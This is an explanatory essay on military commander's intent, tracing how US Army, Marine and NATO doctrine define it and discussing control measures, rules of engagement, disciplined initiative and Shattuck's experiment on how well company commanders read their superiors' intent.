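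The commander's intent also sets limits on subordinates' initiative during execution, so a vague statement leaves them unsure how far they can go.

NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026) deals mainly with operations much larger than a battalion's. There the commander writes an initial intent while the staff is still analysing the mission, and refines it after choosing a course of action, meaning one of several possible plans. NATO describes it as a succinct written account of how the commander visualises the operation. It has no set format, but at a minimum the commander should:

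- establish the purpose of the main activities, in terms of the conditions and objectives to achieve;
- indicate whether those activities will happen at the same time or one after another;
- identify which risks the commander accepts and which not;
- conclude by relating the intent to higher-level objectives.

The American list leaves out the sequence of activities and the risks. Knowing the risks helps a subordinate who has to improvise, because he or she will often be choosing between dangers. The sequence is less clearly useful, since it is part of the plan and may fail with it. NATO also defines "end state" differently, as a political and strategic statement of the conditions for an acceptable conclusion, whereas in American usage even a platoon's operation can have one.

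### A weak intent and a sound one

Here are two invented statements by the battalion commander for the dawn operation. The weak one comes first:

> My intent is to aggressively mass combat power at the bridge and defeat the enemy. A Company will attack past the sawmill at 0200 with mortar support, then pass the tanks across in pairs. B Company will follow and clear the village from south to north. All companies will conduct a river crossing, protect the civilian population and report every thirty minutes. End state: mission complete, battalion ready for further operations.

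And the sound one:

> Purpose: We are cutting off the garrison's fuel to help the brigade isolate it, so that it cannot reinforce the port. Key tasks: Get our tanks over the river, by this bridge or any other way, and to the crossroads before the supply column due there at noon. Keep the enemy in the village from firing on the crossing, so that our fuel trucks can follow. End state: Our tanks hold the crossroads, and no enemy vehicle can reach the town by road. Traffic is crossing the river safely, and civilians can leave the village.

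The two statements are about the same length, but the weak one has more detail about the attack. Most of that detail belongs in the concept of operations, where it can change without changing the intent. If the bridge collapses, the route past the sawmill and the pairs of tanks no longer matter. Nobody reading the weak statement could tell that the tanks were supposed to be somewhere by noon, or that another crossing would do. The sound statement gives the company commander the deadline and permission to use another crossing. If the supply trucks take the farm track, the tank commander can see from the end state that holding the crossroads isn't enough.

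The rest of the weak statement is true of almost any operation. Every battalion, for example, would like to be ready for further operations. In *Disciplined Initiative and The Commander's Intent*, Leakey (2015), a retired officer who taught tactics at the Army's Command and General Staff College, dismisses "aggressively mass effects" by asking whether a unit would ever do so timidly. He also rejects lines such as "conduct river crossing" and general reminders to protect the population. Units already know these from standing procedures or can infer them from the plan.

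The Marine Corps Association's *Commander's Intent* (2001) lists similar faults among Marine commanders. Some intents ran to several pages, some explained what to do and how but not why, and some came from the staff instead of the commander. Commanders also used terms loosely. The phrase "defeat the enemy" in the weak statement needs a definition because it could mean anything from chasing thirty soldiers out of the village to killing or capturing all of them.

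The sound statement still omits risk, which a NATO commander would have to address. For example, the battalion commander might accept leaving some enemy soldiers in the village behind the tanks, but not losing the crossing after the tanks were over. Without this guidance, a company commander short of troops could reasonably clear the last houses first and leave the bridge thinly guarded.

Commanders who struggle to identify the point of their operation can finish a sentence that Dotterer suggests: "If we do nothing else during tomorrow's mission, we must ..." For this battalion, the answer would be to close the supply road by noon. Dotterer thinks that anyone who has completed the sentence has basically written the intent. That may be true for a company, but at battalion level the sentence leaves out the port, which is the reason for closing the road.

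### A dispute about contents

Armies have agreed for more than a century that subordinates should know what the commander intends, but have disagreed about what to tell them and whom to tell. The German army of the late nineteenth century used mission-type orders, but by Patterson's account its senior commanders shared their intentions only with the headquarters that needed them. They worried about security, and thought that knowing too much might damage subordinates' morale or distract them when the plan changed.

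American officers studied the German system after Sherman and others visited Europe in the 1870s. Eben Swift, an instructor at Fort Leavenworth who devised the American five-paragraph order, brought the idea of stating intentions into the U.S. Army. The 1905 field regulations titled the second paragraph of the order "Intentions of the Commanding Officer". Formations larger than a division instead used a letter of instruction, which had no standard format and let the commander explain the plan at whatever length seemed necessary. In 1906 Swift wrote that only the staff needed to know the commander's future intentions, whereas a platoon leader today should know the battalion's intent by heart.

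Ryan blames much of the later confusion on the words "intent" and "intentions". He takes "intent" to mean the overall aim of an operation and "intentions" to mean the plan for achieving it, but commanders and writers of doctrine have used the two interchangeably since 1905. A commander who puts both into one paragraph writes a second concept of operations, which is roughly what many American commanders did in the 1980s and 1990s.

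Before that, stated intentions had almost disappeared from American doctrine. In Vietnam, senior officers could circle above a fight in a helicopter and direct the company commander on the ground by radio, which earned them the nickname "Big Squad Leader in the Sky". Patterson suggests that a company commander with so little latitude would not have gained much from knowing the longer-range plan, though he admits he has no direct evidence for this.

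The US Army's *Operations* (1982), which relied heavily on junior leaders' initiative, brought the idea back. Commanders issuing mission orders had to determine their intent, "what they want to happen to the enemy", make it consistent with their superiors' intent, and communicate it clearly to subordinates. The manual didn't specify further what a statement of intent should contain. According to Ryan, a working definition was dropped from the draft because several other senior leaders disagreed with its chief supporter, General Donn Starry, who had by then left the command responsible for doctrine. Commanders then decided for themselves what to include, and wrote summaries of the maneuver, long instructions about supporting weapons, and a good deal of bravado.

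The Army has changed the required contents several times since. The table follows Ryan up to 1997 and Leakey after that:

| Year | Contents of the statement |
|---|---|
| 1982 | What the commander wants to happen to the enemy |
| 1988 | Why the force has its mission, the results expected, how these help future operations, and in broad terms how to achieve them |
| 1993 | Purpose and end state |
| 1997 | Key tasks and end state, with a broader purpose if the commander wishes |
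| 2010 | End state, with an optional purpose and no key tasks |
| 2012 | Expanded purpose, key tasks and end state |

The main argument in the 1990s was over whether the intent should include method. The 1993 edition left method out and stated that the intent was not a summary of the concept of operations. But the staff college taught a formula of purpose, method, end state and acceptable risk, and most commanders in the field kept using it. Many of them summarized the whole plan under "method." For the 1997 edition, Lieutenant General L.D. Holder ordered a rewrite to make the statements shorter. The writers removed method because the concept of operations already contained it, and risk because commanders should have dealt with it in their guidance for every course of action. They added key tasks, a list of what the force had to do to succeed, whichever plan it followed.

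The same writers nearly removed the purpose too. Some thought it made little sense to end paragraph 2 with a purpose and start paragraph 3 by repeating it. Others replied that there were two levels of purpose, one for the assigned task and one for the operation as a whole. The arguments were evenly matched, and the writers kept the broader purpose as an option.

Ryan calls this a serious mistake. He argues from what subordinates need to know when a plan goes wrong. If only part of the plan fails, for example because the unit that should have breached an obstacle is late, other units can take over its role as long as they know the original plan. If the whole plan collapses, or an unexpected opportunity makes it irrelevant, they need to know the overall purpose and the results that lead to it. Ryan relies on invented situations and a reading of old manuals, not on a comparison of real operations.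 But his argument shows why the purpose in paragraph 2 may not be enough, because that purpose can become irrelevant along with the task. In the village example, a company commander whose tanks no longer need to reach the crossroads has to look at the level above.

A reader who commented on Leakey's article objected that the broader purpose is often useless, and asked why a task force ordered to secure an objective and disrupt the enemy nearby should have to account for the grand plan. The reader supposed that the expanded purpose of the Normandy landings would have been to defeat the Nazi regime and restore international borders, which was true but added nothing useful. The complaint is fair when the purpose comes from too high up. A rifle company at the bridge can use the fact that the brigade wants to keep a garrison away from the port, but the government's war aims would not help it.

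The Marine Corps had its own version of the dispute. Downes (1993), in *The Decline of the Mission/The Rise of Intent*, argued that the intent should focus on the enemy, not on friendly action. He wrote that commanders should state what they mean to do to the enemy and how this will make the enemy behave, but leave out the method and intensity of the action. In his example, a commander would gain a decisive advantage if the enemy moved in a certain direction, and picks one of several ways to force that move. If the chosen plan becomes impossible, subordinates can find another way to force the move only if they know which direction the enemy is supposed to go.

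Downes, a captain in the Marine reserve, thought commanders found such statements hard to write because they narrowed their view too early, going straight from receiving a mission to their scheme of maneuver and then writing an intent to fit. He recommended that they first study the intents of the two commanders above, then turn the map around and look at the battle from the enemy's side. They should then write the intent before returning to the mission and planning the details. This seems good advice for any format, because if a plan fails, an intent written to fit it will probably fail too.

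His insistence on the enemy works less well. It suits an operation to starve a garrison of fuel, but if the company is at the bridge to let refugees cross, the result that matters is that they reach the west bank, and the enemy only has to be kept away. Other Marines did not follow the rule. The Marine Corps Association's *Commander's Intent Defined* gave a definition that the Marine Corps University was adopting. It required an end state covering friendly forces, the enemy and the terrain, and made the purpose and the enemy's critical vulnerability optional. By 2001 the Association was recommending purpose, method and end state, the formula the Army had dropped four years earlier. Its sample for an imaginary war has a four-word purpose, "Restore the Blueland border", but a method that lists two enemy armored brigades and two artillery regiments by number.

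### For and against key tasks

The 1997 change didn't settle the matter in the Army either. Krueger, who observed brigades at one of the Army's training centers, noted in *Commander's Intent and CCIR* that both key tasks and the old formula, which included method, still had many defenders and opponents.

Lists of key tasks grew, as statements of method had before them. According to Leakey, they too often became a "laundry list" of everything the commander thought necessary, and staffs could no longer tell which items were key. Many read a long list as an instruction to adopt a particular course of action, so a paragraph meant to leave subordinates free instead prescribed the method. Some staffs also tried to use the key tasks as criteria for comparing plans, and struggled to decide how many to use and how to weight them. The March 2010 edition of the US Army's *FM 5-0* removed key tasks from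 the intent. Its foreword stated the aim of encouraging flexibility and initiative.

Some in the doctrine community wanted to cut even more and keep only the end state. They thought subordinates could find the broader purpose in the orders of the next two headquarters up, and that key tasks were the same as the essential tasks in the mission statement.

Leakey thought the Army had been too hasty. His main argument concerns parallel planning, in which a higher headquarters and its subordinate units plan at the same time, with warning orders passing between them. A division commander can explain to the division staff what sort of plan he or she has in mind, but the brigade commanders are not in the room and have to start planning from a warning order. The intent is the part of that order most likely to tell them how the division commander sees the operation. Leakey argued that after 2010 they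 had little more than an optional purpose and a "cookie cutter" end state.

The village example supports his point, at least on paper. Suppose the brigade's warning order gives the battalion commander only the end state "garrison isolated". The battalion could start planning a river crossing, an encirclement on foot or a series of raids on supply trucks, and two of the three would be wasted work. If the brigade's intent includes the key task "close the supply road before noon, so that the garrison runs out of fuel", the battalion can drop the slower plans at once and still choose how to cross the river.

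The Army restored key tasks in May 2012. Leakey bases both his case for them and his case against long lists on his experience with staffs, not on counts. The two arguments are compatible, because subordinates who plan in parallel need to know some intermediate results, but commanders who have room to list results tend to list too many. The current rule that an intent should fit into a brief paragraph probably does more to limit these lists than any choice of headings.

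The 1997 manual also said, in a line Ryan quotes, that key tasks should not depend on a specific course of action. "Seize the bridge" does depend on one, because the task disappears if the battalion crosses somewhere else, while "get the tanks over the river" applies wherever it crosses. Ryan applies the same rule to a larger attack. A commander might write that the force must breach the enemy's defenses, destroy its reserve and pass the main effort through. Ryan would have the commander ask instead for an open flank through which the main effort can reach the enemy's rear, and for the enemy to be unable to counterattack from the west. A subordinate who finds a gap in the defenses can then use it without first breaching anything.

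The word "task" is part of the trouble, because an officer who has learned the definitions of seize, block and destroy will expect a key task to look like one of them, and a list of such verbs reads like a set of orders. Ryan wanted to replace "key tasks" with "results or ends expected". Leakey proposed "approach", a short list of tasks, efforts or effects, each with its purpose or level of importance. One of his examples is to control a border to dissuade the enemy from intervening and to isolate insurgents from their support. The Army kept "key tasks" in its 2019 manual and told commanders to include the purpose of each.

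## Setting the limits that the verb does not carry

A company commander can't tell from the task and intent alone how far east the company may go, which buildings it must not shell, or whether it can leave an enemy squad behind. The rest of the order settles these questions, mostly through control measures, which are lines, areas and rules that limit or permit movement and fire. Many are symbols on a map. U.S. Army doctrine leaves room for judgment in most matters, but it treats these symbols as always prescriptive, so an officer can't use that judgment to cross a line the battalion has drawn.

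The most important line is the boundary around a unit's assigned area. Inside it, the commander has full freedom of action unless the order adds constraints, so a company can move without clearing each step with its neighbours. The company can fire rifles and machine guns across the boundary at an enemy it has clearly identified, as long as no friendly troops are in danger, but it has to coordinate with the neighbouring unit before firing mortars or artillery across it.

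### Control measures for movement and fire

Suppose the company in the village example has orders to secure the bridge until the last tank has crossed, so that the battalion's tanks can reach the crossroads. The battalion sets a limit of advance along a ditch just east of the village. Under the U.S. Army's definition, no part of the attacking unit may go past this line, though the unit can post security forces up to it and fire beyond it. The enemy observer is on the ridge, two kilometres past the ditch. The company has to stop him from directing mortar fire onto the bridge, but it can't send a platoon to get him. It must hit him from a distance or ask the battalion to move the line.

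Commanders use a limit of advance to keep attackers from overextending or running into their own side's supporting fire. They usually place it beyond the objective, far enough out for the unit to defend what it has taken. The map symbol for "clear" includes a bar that marks this limit. An officer who receives the task by radio hears only the verb, so the sender has to state the limit.

A direction of attack is a specific direction or route that the attacking force must follow. Battalions and smaller units use it for counterattacks and night attacks, among other cases. The unit normally may not bypass enemy forces in its way. An axis of advance is less restrictive. Most of the unit must move through a general area, but subordinate units can choose their own routes within it, and the commander sets criteria for bypassing enemy forces.

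In the sound version of the battalion's intent, the tanks could cross "by this bridge or any other way". If the battalion also drew a direction of attack across the bridge for the tanks, it would remove most of that freedom. A tank commander who learned of a ford upstream would be encouraged to use it by the intent but forbidden to by the symbol. The drafter can easily miss this conflict because the intent is in a paragraph and the arrow is on a map overlay, and different staff officers may have prepared them.

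No unit may fire into a no-fire area, or fire so that the effects reach it. A commander at any level can set one up to protect scouts, displaced civilians or a cultural monument. The Army allows two exceptions:

- The headquarters that established the area can approve fire into it, mission by mission.
- If an enemy force inside the area attacks a friendly force, the friendly force can fire back in self-defence at an enemy it has positively identified.

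Suppose the battalion puts a no-fire area around the village church, where families are sheltering. If a machine gun in the tower opens fire on the company, the company can shoot back at it. If an enemy soldier in the tower is only watching through binoculars, the company has to ask the battalion before shooting.

In a free-fire area, any weapon system may fire without further coordination with the headquarters that established the area. Normally only a division or higher headquarters establishes one. It can, for example, enclose the ground held by an encircled enemy. Aircraft overhead may still need separate arrangements. A free-fire area would be a poor choice for an inhabited village, because it removes a coordination step at which someone might ask whether civilians are present.

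### Authority that stays higher up

Some decisions remain with a senior commander even when a subordinate is on the spot and could make them sooner. In a defence, for instance, a commander can reserve the decision to open fire by firing first. Senior commanders also do not normally delegate the authority to bypass an enemy force below the battalion task force, a battalion with other units attached. They set bypass criteria, which state the conditions under which subordinates can go around an enemy force without asking and how large that force can be. The unit must immediately report every enemy force and obstacle it bypasses. It normally keeps the enemy under observation until another unit takes over, and prevents the enemy from interfering with the friendly force moving past.

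Suppose the battalion's criteria let the company bypass a squad or less. The company crosses the bridge before dawn and finds twenty enemy soldiers in the houses at the far end of the village. Its commander is tempted to bypass them because the tanks have to reach the crossroads by noon. But the battalion's fuel trucks will use the same road an hour later, and they are much easier to stop than tanks. The battalion commander is responsible for both, which is a good reason to keep the decision at that level. If enemy resistance is crumbling, the battalion commander can accept a greater risk.

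If the battalion can't avoid the enemy altogether, it fixes it in place with part of its force and goes around with the rest. A commander will generally not attempt this if fixing the enemy would take more than a third of the unit's combat power. For a battalion of nine equally strong platoons, the threshold works out like this:

| Platoons needed to fix the enemy | Share of the battalion | Platoons left to go on | Within the rule? |
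|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22% | 7 | Yes |
| 3 | 33% | 6 | Yes, just |
| 4 | 44% | 5 | No |

The Army has the commander give the fixing task to one subordinate unit, so the rule roughly means that one of the battalion's three companies can stay behind. Counting platoons only approximates combat power, because a tank platoon has more of it than a rifle platoon. If casualties reduce the battalion to the strength of seven platoons, a fixing force of three is too large because it exceeds a third of that strength. The battalion could also meet a second enemy force before anyone has relieved the first three platoons. If it used two more platoons to fix that force, five of its nine would be fixing enemies it had meant to avoid.

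Authority over obstacles works similarly. If the company's purpose is to deny the crossing to the enemy, it will want mines. American regional commanders hold the authority to place obstacles and delegate it downwards. A company can normally place obstacles to protect itself within 500 metres of its positions, and its superiors may limit these to wire and mines that a soldier has to set off. The ford in the earlier example was a kilometre upstream, so soldiers at the bridge could not mine it on this authority, however well that would serve the purpose. They would have to move a platoon there or request permission. The brigade may plan to counterattack across the same ford, and it can keep it clear by withholding the authority to place obstacles there.

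### Constraints and tasks that wait

The US Army's *FM 1-02.1* defines a constraint as a restriction from a higher command that "dictates an action or inaction". "Keep one platoon on the west bank" and "Do not put vehicles on the bridge before 0500" are both constraints. Joint doctrine calls a prohibition like the second a "restraint". Its definition of an operational limitation, as reproduced in the online dictionary Multitran, covers actions that higher authority requires or prohibits, along with restrictions such as diplomatic agreements and the concerns of the host nation. A commander may learn about an agreement with the host nation only if the order states the limitation, because nobody could work it out from the ground, the enemy or the task.

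Two common phrases limit when a subordinate may act. A unit will carry out an "on order" task but must wait for the order to begin. It might have to carry out a "be prepared to" task. For example, a company might be ordered to secure a bridge, on order to move to a crossroads, and to be prepared to evacuate a village. Its commander should plan the move as something that will happen and have at least a rough plan for the evacuation. Neither phrase allows the company to start because the moment looks right. The U.S. Army also applies "on order" to permissions. With an on-order obstacle zone, a subordinate gains the authority to place obstacles only after a certain time or event.

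The battle of Austerlitz in 1805 shows why a commander might hold back a unit that is ready to attack. In the U.S. Army's account, Marshal Soult had 16,000 men hidden within reach of the Pratzen Heights and was impatient to attack. Napoleon restrained him while the enemy moved troops off the heights to attack the French right. At 8:45 Napoleon asked how long Soult would need to reach the top. Soult said less than twenty minutes, and Napoleon decided to wait another quarter of an hour. Soult attacked at 9:00 and had taken the heights by 9:30. The right moment depended on what was happening on both flanks, so Soult could not have worked out when to attack from a clearer task or purpose.

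### Rules of engagement and the law of war

Rules of engagement are orders that set out when and how soldiers may use force. Under the standing rules issued by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior American officers, commanders at all levels set rules for their own missions. These must comply with senior commanders' rules, the law of armed conflict, and other applicable international and domestic law. A battalion commander can therefore add a rule against mortar fire near occupied houses, but can't relax one set by the brigade.

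The law of war and the rules of engagement apply whatever the commander's purpose and however urgent it is, so even a determined subordinate may not treat the commander's intent as permission for anything that works. A company that has to get its tanks to a crossroads by noon may have good reason to accept more danger to its own soldiers, but it may not shoot prisoners who are slowing it down.

The rules of engagement and the law of war also apply where a unit has general permission to fire. Ground units can fire beyond a coordinated fire line without further coordination, within the boundaries of the headquarters that set it, but the U.S. Army states that they must still comply with both and that the line does not authorize indiscriminate fire. The same must also be true of a free-fire area, because it too removes the need to coordinate with a headquarters without changing whom soldiers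 may lawfully attack.

No commander can waive the law of war, but different authorities can relax the other limits. The battalion can move the ditch line by radio, and the headquarters that drew the no-fire area can approve a particular shot. To get a rule of engagement relaxed, the company has to ask the authority that set it, which may be several echelons up.

### Sorting the limits at the bridge

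The company's complete order might limit it as follows:

| Limit on the company | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| It must keep the enemy from damaging the bridge or hitting it with direct or observed indirect fire | The verb, "secure" |
| It must continue until the last tank has crossed | The verb requires an end; the battalion chose this one |
| It should not block the roadway with its own wire and vehicles | The purpose |
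| If the bridge falls, it should look for a crossing that can take tanks | The purpose |
| It cannot go past the ditch | Neither: limit of advance |
| It cannot shell the church, or fire so close that fragments hit it | Neither: no-fire area |
| It cannot bypass more than a squad without asking | Neither: bypass criteria |
| It cannot mine the ford from the bridge | Neither: authority over obstacles |
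| It must keep one platoon on the west bank | Neither: constraint |
| It cannot leave for the crossroads until told | Neither: "on order" task |
| It cannot attack civilians or prisoners | Neither: law of war |

A sensible commander could guess some of the limits in the lower rows. The battalion wants civilians to be able to leave the village, so shelling a church full of them would be wrong even without a no-fire area. But nobody could guess that the line is at the ditch, because the battalion might just as well have drawn it at the last house or on top of the ridge, and the company needs to know which.

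The limits can also conflict with the task. The verb requires the company to deal with the observer, the ditch keeps it from going to the ridge, and the constraint takes away a third of its rifle platoons. Each is reasonable by itself, but the battalion has to check whether the company can still secure the bridge under all three, because the company commander has no authority to drop one.

### What tight limits cost

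Suppose the company drives the enemy out of the village by seven in the morning, and the enemy survivors run for the ridge in disorder. The company can shoot at them but has to stop at the ditch. By nine the survivors have dug in around the observer, and the battalion needs a new attack to remove them. The U.S. Army acknowledges that a limit of advance prevents a unit from exploiting success or launching a pursuit, and advises commanders to use one only if they don't want to do either.

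Often a weaker measure is enough. Units normally report when they cross a phase line, an easily recognized feature used for control, but they don't halt there unless ordered to. If the battalion only wants to know when the company reaches the ditch, it can make the ditch a phase line. If it is worried about its own mortar fire on the ridge, it can limit the advance until the mortars have finished. The Army tells commanders to use no more control measures than the mission requires.

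Reserving authority also slows decisions. The U.S. Army warns that overly detailed orders inhibit initiative and force subordinates to refer many decisions to higher headquarters. The company commander who wants to bypass twenty soldiers needs a working radio and a battalion commander who is free to answer. While the company waits for that answer, its tanks may be queued on the bridge, where the observer can see them.

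Loose limits can do more harm when many units share the same few roads. During the German advance through the Ardennes in May 1940, some commanders felt that their assigned routes restricted them too much, and failed to enforce march discipline. Their disregard for the movement plans threatened to delay everyone behind them. On the second morning General von Kleist, who commanded the armoured group, blamed the trouble mainly on independent decisions by lower-level leaders, and threatened offenders with the death penalty if it got worse. One of his corps commanders, Heinz Guderian, ignored several directives meant to reduce risk and achieved significant results anyway. He later offered to resign in a dispute over a pause, and was surprised when Kleist accepted.

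The Army uses this story to argue that commanders should vary how tightly they control subordinates with the situation. The story can't show how much faster the columns would have moved if everyone had obeyed, and Guderian's success makes it an awkward lesson in obedience. But the contrast between the forest and the river is convincing. On a crowded forest road, a commander who left the assigned route could hold up units he couldn't see. At the Meuse, German troops were in close combat and had to cross quickly, and their superiors expected them to use their initiative continuously.

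## Acting when the order no longer fits

The U.S. Army wants subordinates to follow their orders and the plan until they realise that these no longer suit the situation. The enemy may have done something unexpected, a more serious threat may have appeared, or an opportunity may offer a better chance of success than the original plan. The subordinate then acts to achieve the commander's intent and reports when able. The Army calls this disciplined initiative and treats it as a duty, which an officer fails to meet by waiting for instructions when the plan is no longer working.

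### From the task up to the intent

Suppose the company in the village example has taken the bridge, and the battalion's fourteen tanks have begun to cross. At 0530, with four tanks on the east bank, the bridge collapses. The company commander can't reach the battalion by radio. There is a ford a kilometre upstream, just inside the area assigned to the neighbouring B Company. The Army has no checklist for this moment, but its rules fit into a rough sequence:

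1. Find out what has changed. "The bridge is down" could mean a hole that engineers can cover with planks in an hour, so the commander sends someone to look. He or she also needs to know where the enemy and the other friendly units are now.
2. Ask whether the task still serves its purpose. If the bridge were only under heavier fire than expected, the task would be harder but the order would stand. Here nothing is left to secure. The purpose, getting the tanks to the crossroads, is still worth achieving.
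3. Go up one level, to the battalion's intent. The battalion commander wants the tanks across "by this bridge or any other way", and at the crossroads before the supply column arrives at noon. The ford will do if the tanks can get through it in time.
4. Go up another level, to the brigade's intent, which is to keep the garrison away from the port. Usually this only confirms the answer. But if the tank crews on the east bank report that the garrison is already driving north, stopping it matters more than closing its supply road.
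5. Check the limits. None of them, from the ditch to the church, lapsed when the bridge fell. The platoon that has to stay on the west bank can walk upstream to the ford without breaking the constraint.
6. Talk to the neighbours. B Company may have planned mortar fire on the ford, or be about to use it.
7. Decide whether to ask first. If there is time, the commander sends the battalion a description of the situation and a recommended course of action. If there isn't, he or she acts.
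8. Report what happened, what the company is doing about it and what it needs, by runner if the radio is still dead.

The decision to ask first often depends on whether a reply can arrive before the commander has to act. Suppose a runner takes forty minutes each way to the battalion's command post, and the tanks need three hours to get through the ford and drive to the crossroads, so they have to start by 0900. At 0530 the company commander can send the runner and meanwhile have the west-bank platoon check the depth of the water, which doesn't commit anyone to a course of action. If the bridge had collapsed at 0830, the tanks would have had to start before the runner got back.

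Before departing from an order, subordinates consider whether the action furthers the higher commander's intent and whether its benefits outweigh the risk of disrupting the rest of the operation. The U.S. Army lists river crossings, breaches and helicopter assaults among the operations that may need close central control. In a river crossing, a company commander should therefore assume that engineers, mortars and fuel trucks are working to a timetable. In a pursuit, units depend less on each other's timing, so the same commander could improvise with less risk.

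### What the Army permits

Subordinates must depart from their orders when they can't contact the commander, or when they have little time to seize an opportunity. If they are unsure whether to call first or act, the U.S. Army tells them to act, as long as they can do so within the commander's intent. Where possible, they report what they intend to do, then do it unless the commander specifically refuses. In 1941 the Army warned its officers that inaction and missed opportunities would bring harsher censure than an error of judgment.

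An officer who goes beyond these conditions is disobeying orders. A company commander who prefers the ford may not use it while the bridge is standing and the plan is working, or if the battalion commander has refused permission. Higher commanders keep the decisions they have reserved, and the rules of engagement and the law of war still apply.

Lines on the map are a harder case because the Army treats them as binding, yet they are part of an order, and subordinates must sometimes depart from orders. Suppose the observer on the ridge is directing shells onto the tanks at the ford, and the company can't hit him from the village. Sending a platoon past the ditch would serve the intent. But the battalion may have set the limit at the ditch because friendly artillery will fire on the ridge at six, and the company commander has no way of knowing. Crossing a limit is most dangerous when the officer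 doesn't know why the limit was set, so crossing should be close to a last resort.

The Army tells commanders to support subordinates who make good-faith mistakes in training, so that subordinates learn to trust that their commander will back them. This promise does not extend to battle, where a lieutenant who guesses wrong has to rely on that trust.

### Remagen, Sicily and Sinai

On 7 March 1945 a task force from the American 9th Armored Division found the Ludendorff railway bridge at Remagen still standing over the Rhine, according to a student battle study from the US Army Command and General Staff College. In Time magazine's account, Brigadier General William Hoge had hoped to find good sites near Remagen for building bridges later. The Americans' last news of the railway bridge was a two-week-old air reconnaissance report that it was damaged. Hoge's superior, General Leonard, had given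 an open order to keep going and, at the river, to try to establish and hold a crossing. Hoge's troops took the bridge that afternoon.

By this account Hoge was carrying out his orders. But Larson, in an article for Warfare History Network, describes him as acting against standing orders. Ryan writes that leaders nearly ignored an available bridge because they had orders to seize a different one, which is also hard to reconcile with Leonard's open order. The Armored School, which interviewed participants for its own study, cautioned that the lack of detailed plans and the frequent changes of command made some decisions hard to explain. Whatever Hoge's exact orders were, no plan depended on this bridge, so he had to judge from the larger aim of crossing the Rhine that it was worth taking at once.

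The U.S. Army illustrates this with the airborne assault on Sicily in July 1943. About 3,400 American paratroopers were to form a buffer zone ahead of the landings from the sea, but winds of up to forty knots scattered them far from their drop zones. Small groups attacked whatever enemy they found, cut communication lines, blocked roads and ambushed troops. One force with a fraction of its planned strength neutralized sixteen pillboxes that controlled key roads. Some German reports put the number of attackers at ten times the real figure.

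The paratroopers could no longer do their assigned tasks, but they could still keep the enemy away from the beaches from almost any position. They also ran little risk of upsetting the plan, because the wind had already disrupted it. The Army, which took the story from a popular military website, credits the small groups with much of the operation's success but does not try to separate their effect from that of the landings.

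Initiative worked less well for the Israeli army in Sinai in 1956. Its chief of staff, Moshe Dayan, could point a commander to the Suez Canal on the map, give him an axis of advance and 48 hours, and tell him not to call for more men or vehicles. Once, an entire brigade watched while two others fought for an objective. Dayan later blamed the heavy emphasis on improvisation and the lack of strong control. The brigade commanders all knew the goal but had not coordinated their movements.

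Armies tend to retell the cases in which departing from orders ended well. Nobody has counted the officers who did so in 1943 or 1945 and made matters worse, so famous battles are a poor guide to how often subordinates read intent correctly. To measure how often they do, a researcher has to find out what the commander would want and then see what the subordinate does.

### Shattuck's experiment

Shattuck, a lieutenant colonel who taught at West Point, reported such an experiment in the 2000 article *Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence*. It involved four active-duty battalions (two armoured, one mechanized infantry and one cavalry squadron). Shattuck gave each battalion commander a brigade order, based on a real National Training Center scenario, to defend a sector and be prepared to counterattack. The battalion staffs had a week to write their own orders, including a statement of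 intent. Four company commanders in each battalion then had a week to write theirs, and briefed them back to the battalion commander. The company commanders thought they were practising how to write orders.

An investigator read all the orders and wrote two situation reports for each battalion. In one, something kept the companies from completing their mission, but they could still achieve the battalion commander's larger aims. In the other, the companies had completed their mission fairly easily and had to decide what to do next. The researchers thought the battalion commander's intent contained enough information to guide the response in both cases.

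In Shattuck and Woods (2000), *Communication Of Intent In Military Command and Control Systems*, each battalion commander first stated how he expected the company commanders to respond. The company commanders then worked through the reports, thinking aloud on camera. The battalion commanders watched the tapes and judged whether the responses matched the ones they had expected. Former battalion commanders also watched, as neutral observers.

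| Result | Responses | Share of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Battalion commander judged it a match | 17 | 53% |
| Of these, matched only by coincidence | 3 | 9% |
| Of these, substantially different from what he had expected | 3 | 9% |
| Matches left after removing both groups | 11 | 34% |

In the three coincidental matches, the company commanders did what the battalion commander wanted and stayed where they were, but only because they had misread the information. In the other three doubtful cases, the battalion commanders accepted a different decision because the company commander was "thinking along the right lines".

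The percentages are rough because there were only 32 responses. For 11 out of 32, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 20% to 52%. This interval assumes the responses were independent, but they were not, because each officer answered twice and each battalion commander judged eight responses to his own intent. If responses within a battalion had a correlation of 0.1, the 32 would carry about as much information as 19 independent ones, and the interval would widen to roughly 17% to 57%.

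The company commanders who matched their superior's intent began by working out where the friendly and enemy forces were. They referred specifically to the procedures and the intent statement in the battalion order, and acknowledged that they had to coordinate with neighbouring units before acting. Those who failed generally didn't mention the intent statement, and Shattuck found several other faults among them:

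- One decided to reposition his company when there was no time for the move, so the enemy would have hit it in the flank on the way.
- A few would not act without more information.
- Some had information about the enemy but did not use it.
- Some stuck to their assigned mission after a major event next to them had put the larger aim in danger.

In some cases the battalion and company commanders also disagreed about what doctrinal terms meant, which can lead to a wrong decision. Shattuck gives the example of "delay", in which a force normally gives up ground to slow the enemy and gain time. A company commander who thinks "delay" means holding a line will stay put when the battalion commander expects him to fall back.

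The company commanders had worked for their battalion commanders for between a week and 21 months, and Shattuck found no link between time together and how well they matched the intent. With only sixteen officers, the study could have missed a moderate link, but months of working together did not guarantee agreement.

The design is strong because the battalion commanders committed themselves before they saw the company commanders' answers. However, it measures agreement rather than success. A company commander who surprised his superior might have had the better idea, but the experiment did not play out the battle to test this. It also had no comparison group without an intent statement, so the result can't show whether the statements helped. Officers who already understood the plan well may also have been more likely to quote the intent. Shattuck removed doubtful matches but did not report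 rechecking the fifteen mismatches, so 34% is a strict count of matches. The experiment does show that a written intent, two weeks of planning and a briefing back to the commander can still leave officers in real units with different ideas of what to do.

Shattuck and Woods blame part of this on how the battalion commanders wrote their intent. Many of the method sections laid out only one path to the end state, which didn't help subordinates when something unexpected blocked that path. Shattuck and Woods wanted the intent to define a range of acceptable solutions and let the subordinate choose within it.

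They also saw a parallel with earlier research on nuclear power plants, where operators made two kinds of mistake. Some kept following the rules by rote when circumstances required something else. Others adapted without the knowledge or guidance they needed to succeed. Training that corrects only the first mistake may well encourage the second. Shattuck's company commanders made both mistakes. Some clung to the mission, and one planned a move that would have exposed his company.

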